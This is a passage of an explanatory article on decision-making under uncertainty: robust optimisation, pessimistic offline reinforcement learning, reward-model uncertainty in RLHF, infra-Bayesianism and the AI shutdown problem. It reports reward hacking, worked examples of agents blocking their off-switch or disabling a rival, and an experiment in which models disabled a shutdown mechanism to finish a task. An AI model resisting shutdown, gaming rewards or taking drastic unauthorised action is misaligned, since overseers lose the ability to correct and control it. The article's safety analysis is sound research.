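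Another limitation of sets based on relative entropy or chi-squared divergence is that they only reweight outcomes that already occur in the data. If no training image came from a new type of scanner, no distribution in the set includes one. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. A set based on this distance can therefore contain distributions that include slightly altered images nobody has collected.

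With some Wasserstein sets, guarding against the worst case also leads to penalising large weights. Suppose a model predicts y as w × x, and its loss is the absolute error. If the inputs can move by ε on average, the average error can rise by at most ε × |w|. With ε = 0.1, a model with weight 3 and an average error of 1 has a worst case of 1.3, while a model with weight 1 and an average error of 1.1 has a worst case of only 1.2. Statisticians have long penalised large weights to stop models from fitting noise, a practice called *regularisation*, so many developers already use a form of robust optimization without calling it that.

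*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that formulas for a guaranteed Wasserstein radius can be too conservative, and that developers can instead choose one by resampling the data or testing several radii on held-out examples. These methods usually produce a smaller ambiguity set. But held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training data, so they reveal little about how much future data will differ.

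### Do robust models beat good ordinary ones?

Large neural networks can fit every training example. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) has nothing to correct, and the poor performance on some groups appears only with new examples. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, addressed this by adding unusually strong regularisation or stopping the training early. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

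Regularisation may account for much of learning systems' protection against worst cases. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) compared group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) on five datasets with simpler methods that give small groups more weight or sample them more often. Adding random noise during training did about as well as the usual regularisation or slightly better, and a resampling method with such noise came close to the best known results on several datasets.

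Ordinary models also differ a good deal in how they treat the worst group. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives these average scores over five datasets for models trained without a robust objective:

| Model | Mean score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 72.9 | 46.0 |
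| TabICL, a network pretrained on other tables | 73.6 | 47.5 |

Switching from the plain network to TabICL raises the worst group's score by almost three points. On a dataset about bank customers, replacing the plain network with XGBoost lowers that score by eight. A robust method that beats the plain network by a few points may therefore be no better than a well-chosen ordinary model.

*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It tested a new robust method, ALSO, on 14 datasets, and ALSO outperformed both a standard training method and earlier robust methods on most of them. But these datasets had large shifts, rare classes or extreme values, which is where robust training should help most.

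*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) points out that robust training gives up some average performance to do better on hard cases, and need not beat ordinary training when the shift is milder than the worst one in the set. For instance, if the smaller group's share rises only from 10% to 12%, a developer who chose Y gets an error rate of 7.6% instead of 6.6%. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), earlier guarantees covered either no shift or the worst possible one, while most developers face something in between.

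The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a further problem caused by mislabelled data. If many labels in one group are wrong, that group's loss stays high however good the model is. Group DRO then keeps giving that group a high weight, and the model learns the errors.

Group DRO can also direct effort during training. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained language models on maths problems, which they grouped by how often the model currently solved them. One version gave more weight to groups with high losses. Another allowed more attempts at hard problems but kept the average number of attempts the same. They measured how often at least one of eight answers was correct, and found these relative gains over training that treated all problems alike:

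| Model size | More weight | More attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| 4 billion | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| 8 billion | 9.0% | 9.2% |

A relative gain of 10% would raise a score of 50% to 55%. These improvements are useful, but a comparison with uniform training cannot show whether worst-case reasoning is better than simpler ways of favouring hard problems.

### Planning with unknown transitions

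A robot or a factory controller makes many choices in a row, and each choice affects its later options. Engineers usually model this as a *Markov decision process*. In each state s, the agent chooses an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ below 1.

In a *robust* Markov decision process, the agent knows only a set 𝒫(s, a) that contains the transition probabilities. The worst-case value v(s) of a state then satisfies a robust version of the *Bellman equation*, which *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives in this form:

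v(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) × v(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Suppose a machine earns 10 a day if it runs fast and 7 if it runs slowly. A breakdown costs 20 and takes a day to repair. The daily chance of a breakdown is 5% at the slow speed and somewhere between 10% and 30% at the fast one. With γ = 0.9, a working machine has these values:

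| Speed | Chance of a breakdown | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10% | 75.2 |
| Fast | 30% | 36.2 |
| Slow | 5% | 58.4 |

A robust planner runs the machine slowly, but a planner who could show that the risk at the fast speed was below about 18% would run it fast.

To solve the equation, a program starts with any guess for the values, calculates the right-hand side, and uses the result as its next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so 50 rounds with γ = 0.9 remove more than 99% of it. The method works because the imaginary opponent can choose the worst probabilities for each state and action separately, so each round involves many small problems instead of a single large one.

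Without such independence, even finding the worst case for a fixed plan can be NP-hard. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves this by showing that a fast method could also be used to check whether a road network has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. If the sets are convex and independent across states, but not between actions in the same state, the problem is still solvable. The best plan may then have to randomise, as with the coin toss between f and g. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent should choose one of two actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%.

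Assuming independence can also discard useful knowledge, as rectangular credal sets do for Ellsberg's urn. Another of Grand-Clément's examples is like a pair of buttons, exactly one of which always gives a prize. An agent that doesn't know which one works can find out by pressing either, then win every time after that. But if the model treats the buttons as independent, the worst case is that neither works, so a robust planner has no reason to press either.

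### Learning from old records

In *offline reinforcement learning*, a program learns from data that others have collected, such as hospital records, and cannot try anything itself. It may choose an action that looks good only by luck. Suppose a hospital has tried each of 20 rare treatments on three patients, and each treatment really cures half of patients. There is a 93% chance that at least one treatment will have cured all three of its patients. If one does, a program that goes by the highest cure rate will prefer it to a common treatment that cured 600 of 1,000 patients.

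The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means judging each action by the lower end of a confidence interval. The 95% interval is about 57% to 63% for the common treatment and 29% to 100% for a rare one that cured all three patients, so a pessimistic program chooses the common one. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain what this guarantees. If every interval contains the true value, then

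true value of the best action − true value of the chosen action ≤ true value of the best action − its lower bound

The chosen action is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound of the best action. Uncertainty about the other actions therefore doesn't matter. The same reasoning applies when we compare the program's choice with the common treatment, so the choice can be at most about six percentage points worse.

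Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this to sequences of decisions. At each step, their method values an action at

estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − penalty

where the penalty is larger if the data contain few similar cases. Methods without such a penalty generally need data on every plan the program might choose. If a treatment involves 20 decisions between two options, and each sequence of decisions leads to a different condition, there are more than a million plans. A pessimistic program needs good data only on the plan that we want it to match. Jin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no other method can do much better.

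A pessimistic program cannot discover that a neglected treatment is better. Manski made the same complaint about doctors who keep to the usual treatment out of inertia. Programs that can experiment therefore often favor uncertain actions instead. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they add a bonus to these actions so that they will try them and learn from the results. This is reasonable in a simulator but dangerous with patients.

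### Rewards that may be wrong

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which responses they would prefer. The language model then learns to give responses with high predicted rewards. Some responses score highly only because the reward model is wrong, for example because it overrates long or flattering ones. This problem is called *reward hacking*, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as decision-making with a misspecified model. It also resembles choosing a rare treatment, since searching through many responses tends to pick the ones with overestimated rewards.

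One defence is to train several reward models and distrust responses whose scores differ between models. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 10 and the other two at 0, while all ten score a second response at 6. Ranking by average score favours the first response, 8 to 6, but ranking by lowest score favours the second, 6 to 0. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that both rules are extreme cases of the tilting formula from robust control. The formula scores the first response at 7.0 with a penalty of 10 and at 1.6 with a penalty of 1.

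A third common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that this approximates the same formula, but it can be far too pessimistic. With a penalty of 0.5, it scores the disputed response at about −8, although no reward model scored it below 0. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models, and with five the typical error is about 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small groups of models, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score.

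Researchers have also tested pessimism in *best-of-N* sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and a program returns the one with the highest predicted reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that results can get worse once N is too large, and propose a pessimistic method that avoids this. They also prove a limit on how well any method can do. For example, if good responses make up 1% of what the model writes and the typical error in predicted reward is 0.1, every method falls at least 0.25 short of the best achievable reward in some cases.

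Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found that earlier method too conservative, because it discourages all unusual responses equally. They instead trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses to grade-school maths problems. When the second network predicts badly, the response is probably unusual, and the program lowers its score. With a language model of 3 billion parameters and N = 512, the accuracy was:

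| Selection by | Grade-school maths | Harder maths | Varied reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On grade-school maths, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% at a smaller N, so the penalty prevented a real decline. But on the other two tests, the program did best when it chose the most typical response without using the reward model. The penalty seems to have helped there mainly by counteracting a poor reward model, so these results provide little evidence of how much it would add to a good one.

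Some training methods make unreliable rewards more influential. GRPO, a popular one, rescales the rewards for several responses to the same question so that they always have the same spread. Rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 have nearly the same effect as rewards of 0 and 1, even if the difference of 0.01 is noise. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports that accounting for the reward model's uncertainty reduced reward hacking on three preference datasets.

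Developers can also train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) does this with rankings of several responses and allows for some rankings being wrong. The worst-case ranking is always the reverse of the model's current one, so the program doesn't need to search the 3.6 million possible rankings of ten responses. The method largely kept its performance when the rankings were accurate and did better than the non-robust version when they were noisy.

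These methods work less well when the errors are systematic. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that robust preference training protects only against the shifts that its ambiguity set represents. If most raters prefer long answers regardless of quality, accurate rankings will be rare in the data, which violates the assumption that mistaken rankings are rare. An ensemble of reward models has the same weakness, because all its models can learn the raters' bias and make the same mistake.

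## Would capable AI agents use imprecise probabilities, and should they?

Developers can choose to make a learning system pessimistic. But some AI safety researchers have argued that a capable enough agent will end up acting on precise probabilities whatever its developers choose, because others could exploit it otherwise.

### The coherence argument

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces this argument to Steve Omohundro, who sketched it in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed it in 2015. It relies on a theorem much like Savage's. An agent acts as if it maximises expected utility with precise credences if its preferences are complete, transitive, independent and continuous. (Continuity means that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you would swap B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, but not when it is large enough.) The argument then needs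 three premises:

- An agent that violates any of these axioms is open to a money pump.
- Capable AI agents will not be open to money pumps, because developers will work hard to make them competent and will abandon the ones that are not.
- Knowing that an agent maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three. The first fails because nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents who violate continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but refuses to swap B for any gamble that might yield C. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, or even a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be unwise, but the penny does remove the risk, so the agent has no guaranteed loss.

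Completeness matters more for imprecise probabilities, because an agent with a credal set may leave some acts unranked. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that AI agents need not satisfy this axiom either, since an agent that remembers what it has turned down can avoid the money pump from f to h to m. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict an agent's behaviour, whereas Thornley is asking how it actually decides. Thornley's agent looks like one with complete preferences within a single series of trades, but may not across separate occasions. It could choose h over a version of f with 0.5 added to each payoff one day, and the original f over h the next, which no complete ranking allows.

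Bales disputes the second premise, arguing that immunity to money pumps helps an agent less and takes more resources than it seems to. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and have the right goods to trade. An agent with perfectly coherent preferences can still fall for false information or give in to threats. Calculating exact expected utility takes too much computation if the agent describes the world in detail, and developers could put the same effort into teaching the agent about finance. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet boards have survived competition. This last example is fairly weak because a board is several people, not one agent, but the general point about resources seems right.

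The third premise fails because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Take an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. It maximises expected utility if it most values having a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. To predict anything, we need to know something about the agent's goals, and the theorem doesn't provide that.

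Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that development will push AI agents towards approximately maximising expected utility, especially in situations that they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk. For example, a trading program with imprecise credences might refuse both of Elga's bets and earn nothing, while a program that accepts both earns $5. If developers score programs by profit, training will favour the second. But the second program could also have imprecise credences, and earn the $5 by picking a suitable distribution from its credal set and using it for both bets. Training would then make its behaviour look precise on tasks like those it trained on, without determining what it does on other tasks.

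### How coherent are language models?

For beliefs, the counterpart of a money pump is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them at their own stated probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of various movements in share prices, one question at a time, and calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. One model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. At those prices, a trader could buy a bet that pays $1 if the small fall happens and another that pays $1 if the small rise happens, sell a bet that pays $1 if either happens, and keep about 3 cents whatever the share price did.

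The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer and more capable than GPT-OSS-120B, fell in between. So more capable models are not always more coherent, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate on these questions. Irrelevant details, such as a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Its incoherence almost vanished when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a share in a single prompt.

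These results should not be read as a sign of imprecise credences. An agent with a credal set has a buying price for each bet that is no higher than its selling price, and no trader can guarantee a profit against those prices. A model that gives inconsistent single numbers fails the standards for both precise and imprecise credences. Models may still do well compared with people, since Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) found GPT-5's probability judgements more coherent than those of untrained participants.

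Developers could also train for coherence directly. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the trader's guaranteed profit as a training signal. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training against Dutch books of limited complexity, and predicts that models would then be coherent in new cases up to that complexity but not beyond it. This training would make models more like precise Bayesians even if no one had exploited them.

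Preferences are harder to test than probabilities. *Utility Engineering* (2025) made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models were more decisive and had fewer cyclic preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven later models, and the rankings predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them. As its title indicates, there was still a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) checked whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved version of A to B, and found models less coherent than earlier work had suggested.

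A model with intransitive preferences would fail a forced-choice test of transitivity, but so would a model that cannot rank A against B and picks arbitrarily. Forced choices therefore can't show whether a model's preferences are inconsistent or only incomplete. Researchers could learn more by letting models decline to choose, then checking whether a small improvement to one option changes their response.

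### Language models and Ellsberg's urns

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave several small open models a choice between two urns. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, the other held 50 red and black balls in an unspecified mix, and drawing a red ball won. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people do. One model seemed neutral only because its choices followed the order in which the options appeared.

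These choices are weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than they look. A model with a credence of one half in red for both urns is indifferent between them, so it loses nothing by always taking the known one. Red was also always the winning colour, so a model might have chosen the known urn because its credence in red for the unknown urn was slightly below one half. To measure the aversion, researchers would have to lower the known odds until the model switched to the unknown urn, as Dimmock and colleagues did with American households. If a model still chose a known 30% chance over the unknown urn, whichever colour won, it would clearly be ambiguity averse.

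Other studies are relevant but don't answer the question. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, used Ellsberg-style urns to measure how closely the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed expected utility. Helzner points out that the measure cannot detect ambiguity aversion, because it assumes a single probability for each event. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked models from 2023 and 2024 classic psychology questions. On questions about preferences, more advanced models gave more humanlike answers. Claude 3 Opus gave the usual human response to four of six questions, and the older Claude 2 to one. On questions about beliefs, more advanced models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly.

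Bini and colleagues conjecture that language models' human-like preferences come partly from training on people's feedback. If so, a model might pick up the aversion to unknown odds that about half of people show, whether or not that is sensible for an AI agent. Asking models to act as rational investors who maximise expected utility made their answers only modestly more rational.

### Infra-Bayesianism

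Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel give a more basic reason for AI agents to have imprecise beliefs. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior over hypotheses, and the main proofs that it will learn assume that one of these hypotheses is true. In the real world, none of them will be true, because the world contains the agent's own computer along with everything else, and a complete model of the world would have to be bigger than the agent.

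The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes an agent that assumes a coin has some fixed bias and treats every bias as equally likely. The coin actually lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. By the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that is about to stop appearing. Because the runs keep getting longer, the agent is wrong for longer each time and never settles on a good prediction.

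A reader of the essay objected that an agent can sometimes identify the right hypothesis without being able to compute it. Suppose a hidden function takes a network and returns either the size of the largest group of points that all connect to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to calculate for large networks, but a learner can tell which one the function returns by submitting a network in which every point connects to every other. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no practical set of hypotheses will include an exact description of the universe. That seems right, although an agent may do well with a hypothesis that is only nearly true.

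*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Appel introduced in 2020, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Suppose an agent bets on each bit in a long string before it appears. It wins $1.10 if it is right, loses $1 if it is wrong, and may also decline to bet. Every second bit is 0. The rest are arbitrary, and whatever produces them may be able to foresee the agent's bets, even random ones. The hypothesis "every second bit is 0" is then a credal set containing every distribution that follows the rule. Over 100 bits, two agents that both know the rule would earn these amounts on average:

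| Agent | If the other bits are random | If the other bits always go against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on every bit, treating the others as tosses of a fair coin | $57.50 | $5 |
| Bets only on every second bit | $55 | $55 |

An infra-Bayesian agent maximises its worst-case expected payoff, so it bets only on every second bit. By skipping the other bits, it gives up $2.50 if they are harmless and saves $50 if they are not.

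The agent also has to learn which rule holds. It starts with an ordinary prior over many rules, such as "every second bit is 0" and "every third bit is 1", each with its own credal set. For each policy, it finds the worst-case value under each rule and averages these values using the prior. It then chooses the policy with the highest average. The agent therefore has precise credences about which rule holds, but no precise credences about what that rule leaves open. Averaging also makes the agent less pessimistic than plain maximin would. For example, the hypothesis that a meteor will destroy everything whatever the agent does lowers every policy's score equally, so it doesn't affect the choice.

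### What the guarantees cover

The proofs compare what the agent earns with what it could have guaranteed by knowing the right rule from the start (55 cents a bit in the example). The shortfall is called its regret. A set of hypotheses is *learnable* if some agent's average regret shrinks towards zero whichever hypothesis is right. An agent with a learnable set that includes "every second bit is 0" will therefore earn close to 55 cents a bit or more in the long run, however the other bits behave.

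This target is modest because the guarantee doesn't count missed profit. If the other bits all turned out to be 1, someone with hindsight could have earned $1.10 a bit. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that competing with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis is easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved bounds on regret for some problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, each with an unknown credal set of outcomes. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) continues this work. An agent in the open world would need far richer hypotheses, and no one has proved that it could learn them with a realistic amount of computation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports the result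 stated in its title. That result is to be expected of an agent designed for the worst case, so it matters more how much worse the agent performs in ordinary conditions.

Infra-Bayesianism also has an answer to the problem of changing plans. On hearing that the ball from Ellsberg's urn is not yellow, a Gamma-maximin agent wants to swap its bet on black or yellow for one on red or yellow. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps count of what each bet would have earned if the ball had been yellow. If λ is again the probability of black, yellow has probability 2/3 − λ and both bets would have paid:

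black or yellow: λ + (2/3 − λ) = 2/3

red or yellow: 1/3 + (2/3 − λ) = 1 − λ, which could be as low as 1/3

The agent keeps its original bet without needing a rectangular credal set, but it does this by giving weight to an outcome it knows did not happen. Elga's complaint about Sally applies again, since someone who cares only about money could ask why a yellow ball that nobody drew should affect the choice between red and black.

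The essay on Bayesianism also gives a betting argument for this approach. A predictor, Omega, can ask Bob either of two yes-or-no questions. Each answer has an even chance of being yes, and a bet again wins $1.10 or loses $1. Bob thinks the bet is favourable, but Omega asks him a question he would get wrong if there is one, and there is a 3/4 chance of that. On average he loses 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10 = $0.475 a round, while an infra-Bayesian agent declines to bet.

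The essay calls this a Dutch book, although Bob still wins a quarter of the time. With precise credences, he could also protect himself by suspecting that Omega chooses questions he will get wrong, much as some of Ellsberg's subjects may have suspected the experimenter. This suspicion would be reasonable after losing 75 of the last 100 rounds, although the essay treats it as an odd belief about cause and effect.

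### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a more cautious kind of agent in 2020, in a paper on pessimism about "unknown unknowns". It has a probability for each of its models of the world. It takes the most probable ones until their total reaches a chosen threshold, then picks the plan with the best worst case among those models. Suppose it has four models and two plans:

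| Plan | Model 1 (60%) | Model 2 (25%) | Model 3 (10%) | Model 4 (5%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 8.45 |
| Familiar | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.85 |

With a threshold of 80%, the agent considers the first two models and chooses the untried plan, whose worst case is 9, compared with 6 for the familiar plan. With a threshold of 95%, it also considers the third model and chooses the familiar plan, whose worst case is now 5, compared with 1 for the untried plan. The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human expert, make the decision. It does so roughly when it expects the mentor to achieve more than its own plan's worst case, for example 7 when that worst case is 5. Handing over the decision matters because a pessimistic agent explores very little, and watching the mentor gives it another way to learn.

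Cohen and Hutter proved that such an agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. They also proved that, if the threshold is high enough, the agent is very unlikely to cause any kind of event that has never happened before, even if its designers did not think to forbid it. This property is attractive to anyone worried about unawareness. But the proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models, an assumption Kosoy and Appel want to avoid. The two approaches deal with different problems, and nobody seems to have fully combined them.

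Yoshua Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that developers build a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own. It would consider many theories that fit the data and weigh them by their probability, so that it stays uncertain where the theories disagree. People could then use it to check what other AI agents propose to do. Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and gives an action a 0.1% chance of serious harm, while another has a probability of 10% and puts that chance at 30%. The weighted average is about 3%, so a check based on the average allows the action if the limit is 5%.

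Bengio, Cohen and others had already proposed a more cautious check in 2024, which uses the most alarming theory that is still plausible given the evidence. If a theory with a 10% probability counts as plausible, the check uses that theory's figure of 30% and blocks the action. Most of the caution comes from considering many theories and from where people set the limits. A Scientist AI assigns an ordinary probability to each theory, and only the final check resembles Gamma-maximin.

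### Does safety require uncertainty?

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) derives the first of its three requirements, uncertainty, from a game in which a robot wants what a human wants but does not know what that is. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who may let it act or switch it off.

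Benavoli and colleagues prove that when people sometimes make the wrong decision, a robot will stay under their supervision only if it takes account of its uncertainty about what they want. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to the human has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6 if the human always decides correctly, and 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4 if the human decides wrongly a fifth of the time. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, it expects 10 from acting and only 8 from deferring to the same fallible human.

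This is a good argument for uncertainty, but not for imprecision, because the robot in the example has a precise credence of 0.6. Uncertainty is also not always enough to make a robot accept shutdown. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot may avoid shutdown even if the human is rational and shares its goals, when the two observe different things. For example, the robot might expect the human to stop a useful action because the human lacks a fact that the robot knows.

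The argument for incomplete preferences applies first to people. When developers collect comparisons to train a language model, they usually make raters choose one of two answers. A rater who cannot rank the answers may choose the first today and the second tomorrow. A robot learning from these choices then takes the inconsistency for error and has less reason to defer to the rater. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot should allow for options that people cannot rank. Developers could start by giving raters a "can't compare" button, separate from the one for a tie.

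### The off switch

Incomplete preferences may also make an AI agent easier to switch off. Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, a useful agent will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists six assumptions behind the theorem, including that preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available. It adds that many agents would probably think they could do more good by staying on.

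Thornley's proposed solution is to train agents that have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. Suppose an agent will make 10 components if someone switches it off tonight and 100 if it runs all week, and that each is equally likely. It can block the button, but doing so takes time and costs one component:

| Plan | If it stops tonight | If it runs all week | Expected number |
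|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Block the button | 9 | 99 | 99 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of components will block the button, because then it always runs all week. An agent that compares plans separately for each length of time it might run leaves the button alone, since blocking it means making one fewer component either way. This agent can still be useful, because it prefers making 100 components to 90 in a full week. But if blocking the button didn't reduce output, the two plans would be equal for each length of time, and the agent's preferences would no longer rule out blocking it. So the proposal depends on resistance nearly always reducing what the agent achieves.

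Benavoli and colleagues prefer a strict order of priority, in which no amount of success at a task can make up for disobeying an instruction to shut down. This requires giving up continuity, the axiom for which Bales found no money pump. But an agent with these priorities will sacrifice any amount of success at its task to reduce the chance of disobedience by one in a billion, so it might spend the whole week checking that its shutdown button works instead of doing the task.

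The problem also arises in practice. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the developer's system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take priority.

### Risks of precise and imprecise credences

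Precise credences can lead an agent to take too much risk when its prior is wrong. Suppose an action gains 1 unless it causes a disaster, in which case it loses 1,000. If the agent's credence in the disaster is 1 in 2,000, the action has an expected utility of about 0.5. If the right figure is 1 in 500, the expected utility is about −1. An agent that searches through thousands of possible actions will tend to find ones whose risks it has underestimated, just as a hospital program may pick a rare treatment that looked good only by luck. A Gamma-maximin agent would refuse the action if its probabilities for the disaster ranged as high as 1 in 500. But an agent that misjudges its prior may also misjudge its credal set.

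A worst-case rule can also make an agent useless. If doing nothing is safe and every other act ends badly in some plausible model, the agent does nothing. Cohen and Hutter's mentor reduces this problem by showing the agent that familiar actions are safe, so this approach works best where a competent person has already done something similar.

The same rule can lead to drastic action when doing nothing is not safe. Suppose a rival system might launch an attack that would cause a loss of 1,000, and the agent can disable the rival first at a loss of 50. The agent's best guess is that an attack has a probability of 1%, but its credal set runs from 0.1% to 20%. On the best guess, waiting has an expected loss of 10, so the agent should wait. Gamma-maximin uses the 20% probability, which gives waiting an expected loss of 200, so the agent disables the rival. People who want cautious AI usually want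 it to avoid risky acts, but the rule does not distinguish between avoiding a risky act and removing a threat.

A pessimistic agent guards against the outcomes that are worst according to its own utility function. If it has the wrong goal, it may count being switched off among those outcomes and take precautions against it. Worst-case reasoning therefore doesn't remove the need to give the agent the right goal, and it could make an agent with the wrong goal more dangerous.

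Maximality and E-admissibility permit the agent either to attack its rival or to wait, because attacking has higher expected utility under some of its probability distributions and waiting does under others. Its choice then depends on something else, such as a habit from training or the wording of a prompt. Developers who use a permissive rule need to choose that tie-breaker deliberately, for instance by having the agent ask a person whenever a permitted act is irreversible.

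Inertia is an obvious tie-breaker, but it is only as safe as the status quo. If a program that runs a chemical plant leaves the valves as they are while the pressure is rising, the tank may burst. As with John's insurance, the description of the status quo also matters. If an agent treats its own continued operation as the status quo, inertia gives it a reason to resist being switched off. The agent's designers would need to specify a fallback for each kind of task and test that it is safe. For a chemical plant, the fallback might be a slow, controlled shutdown with an operator watching.

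## How should one act when clueless about long-run effects?

Most acts have effects that nobody will ever trace. If you stop traffic to help a stranger across the road, one of the drivers gets home a minute later and may conceive a different child that night. That child may have descendants for centuries, some of whom may do great good or great harm. According to *consequentialism*, the right act is the one with the best total consequences. These distant effects therefore count, and they may easily outweigh the help you gave.

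The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that consequentialists have almost no idea which acts are right. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The problem is now called *cluelessness*, the lack of a justified view on which of two acts has the better total consequences.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many of these cases involve what she called *simple cluelessness*, which doesn't prevent a decision. You have no more reason to think that the delayed driver's child will turn out badly than to think the same of the child they would otherwise have had. The distant effects therefore cancel out in expectation, and you can decide by the benefit to the stranger.

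*Complex cluelessness* arises when you have reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. For example, the Against Malaria Foundation provides bed nets that save children's lives. This may increase the population, or reduce it if parents who expect their children to survive have fewer children. A larger population may speed up technological progress, but it may also use up resources or make politics less stable. These effects may be much larger than the direct benefit, and there is no reason to think they cancel out exactly.

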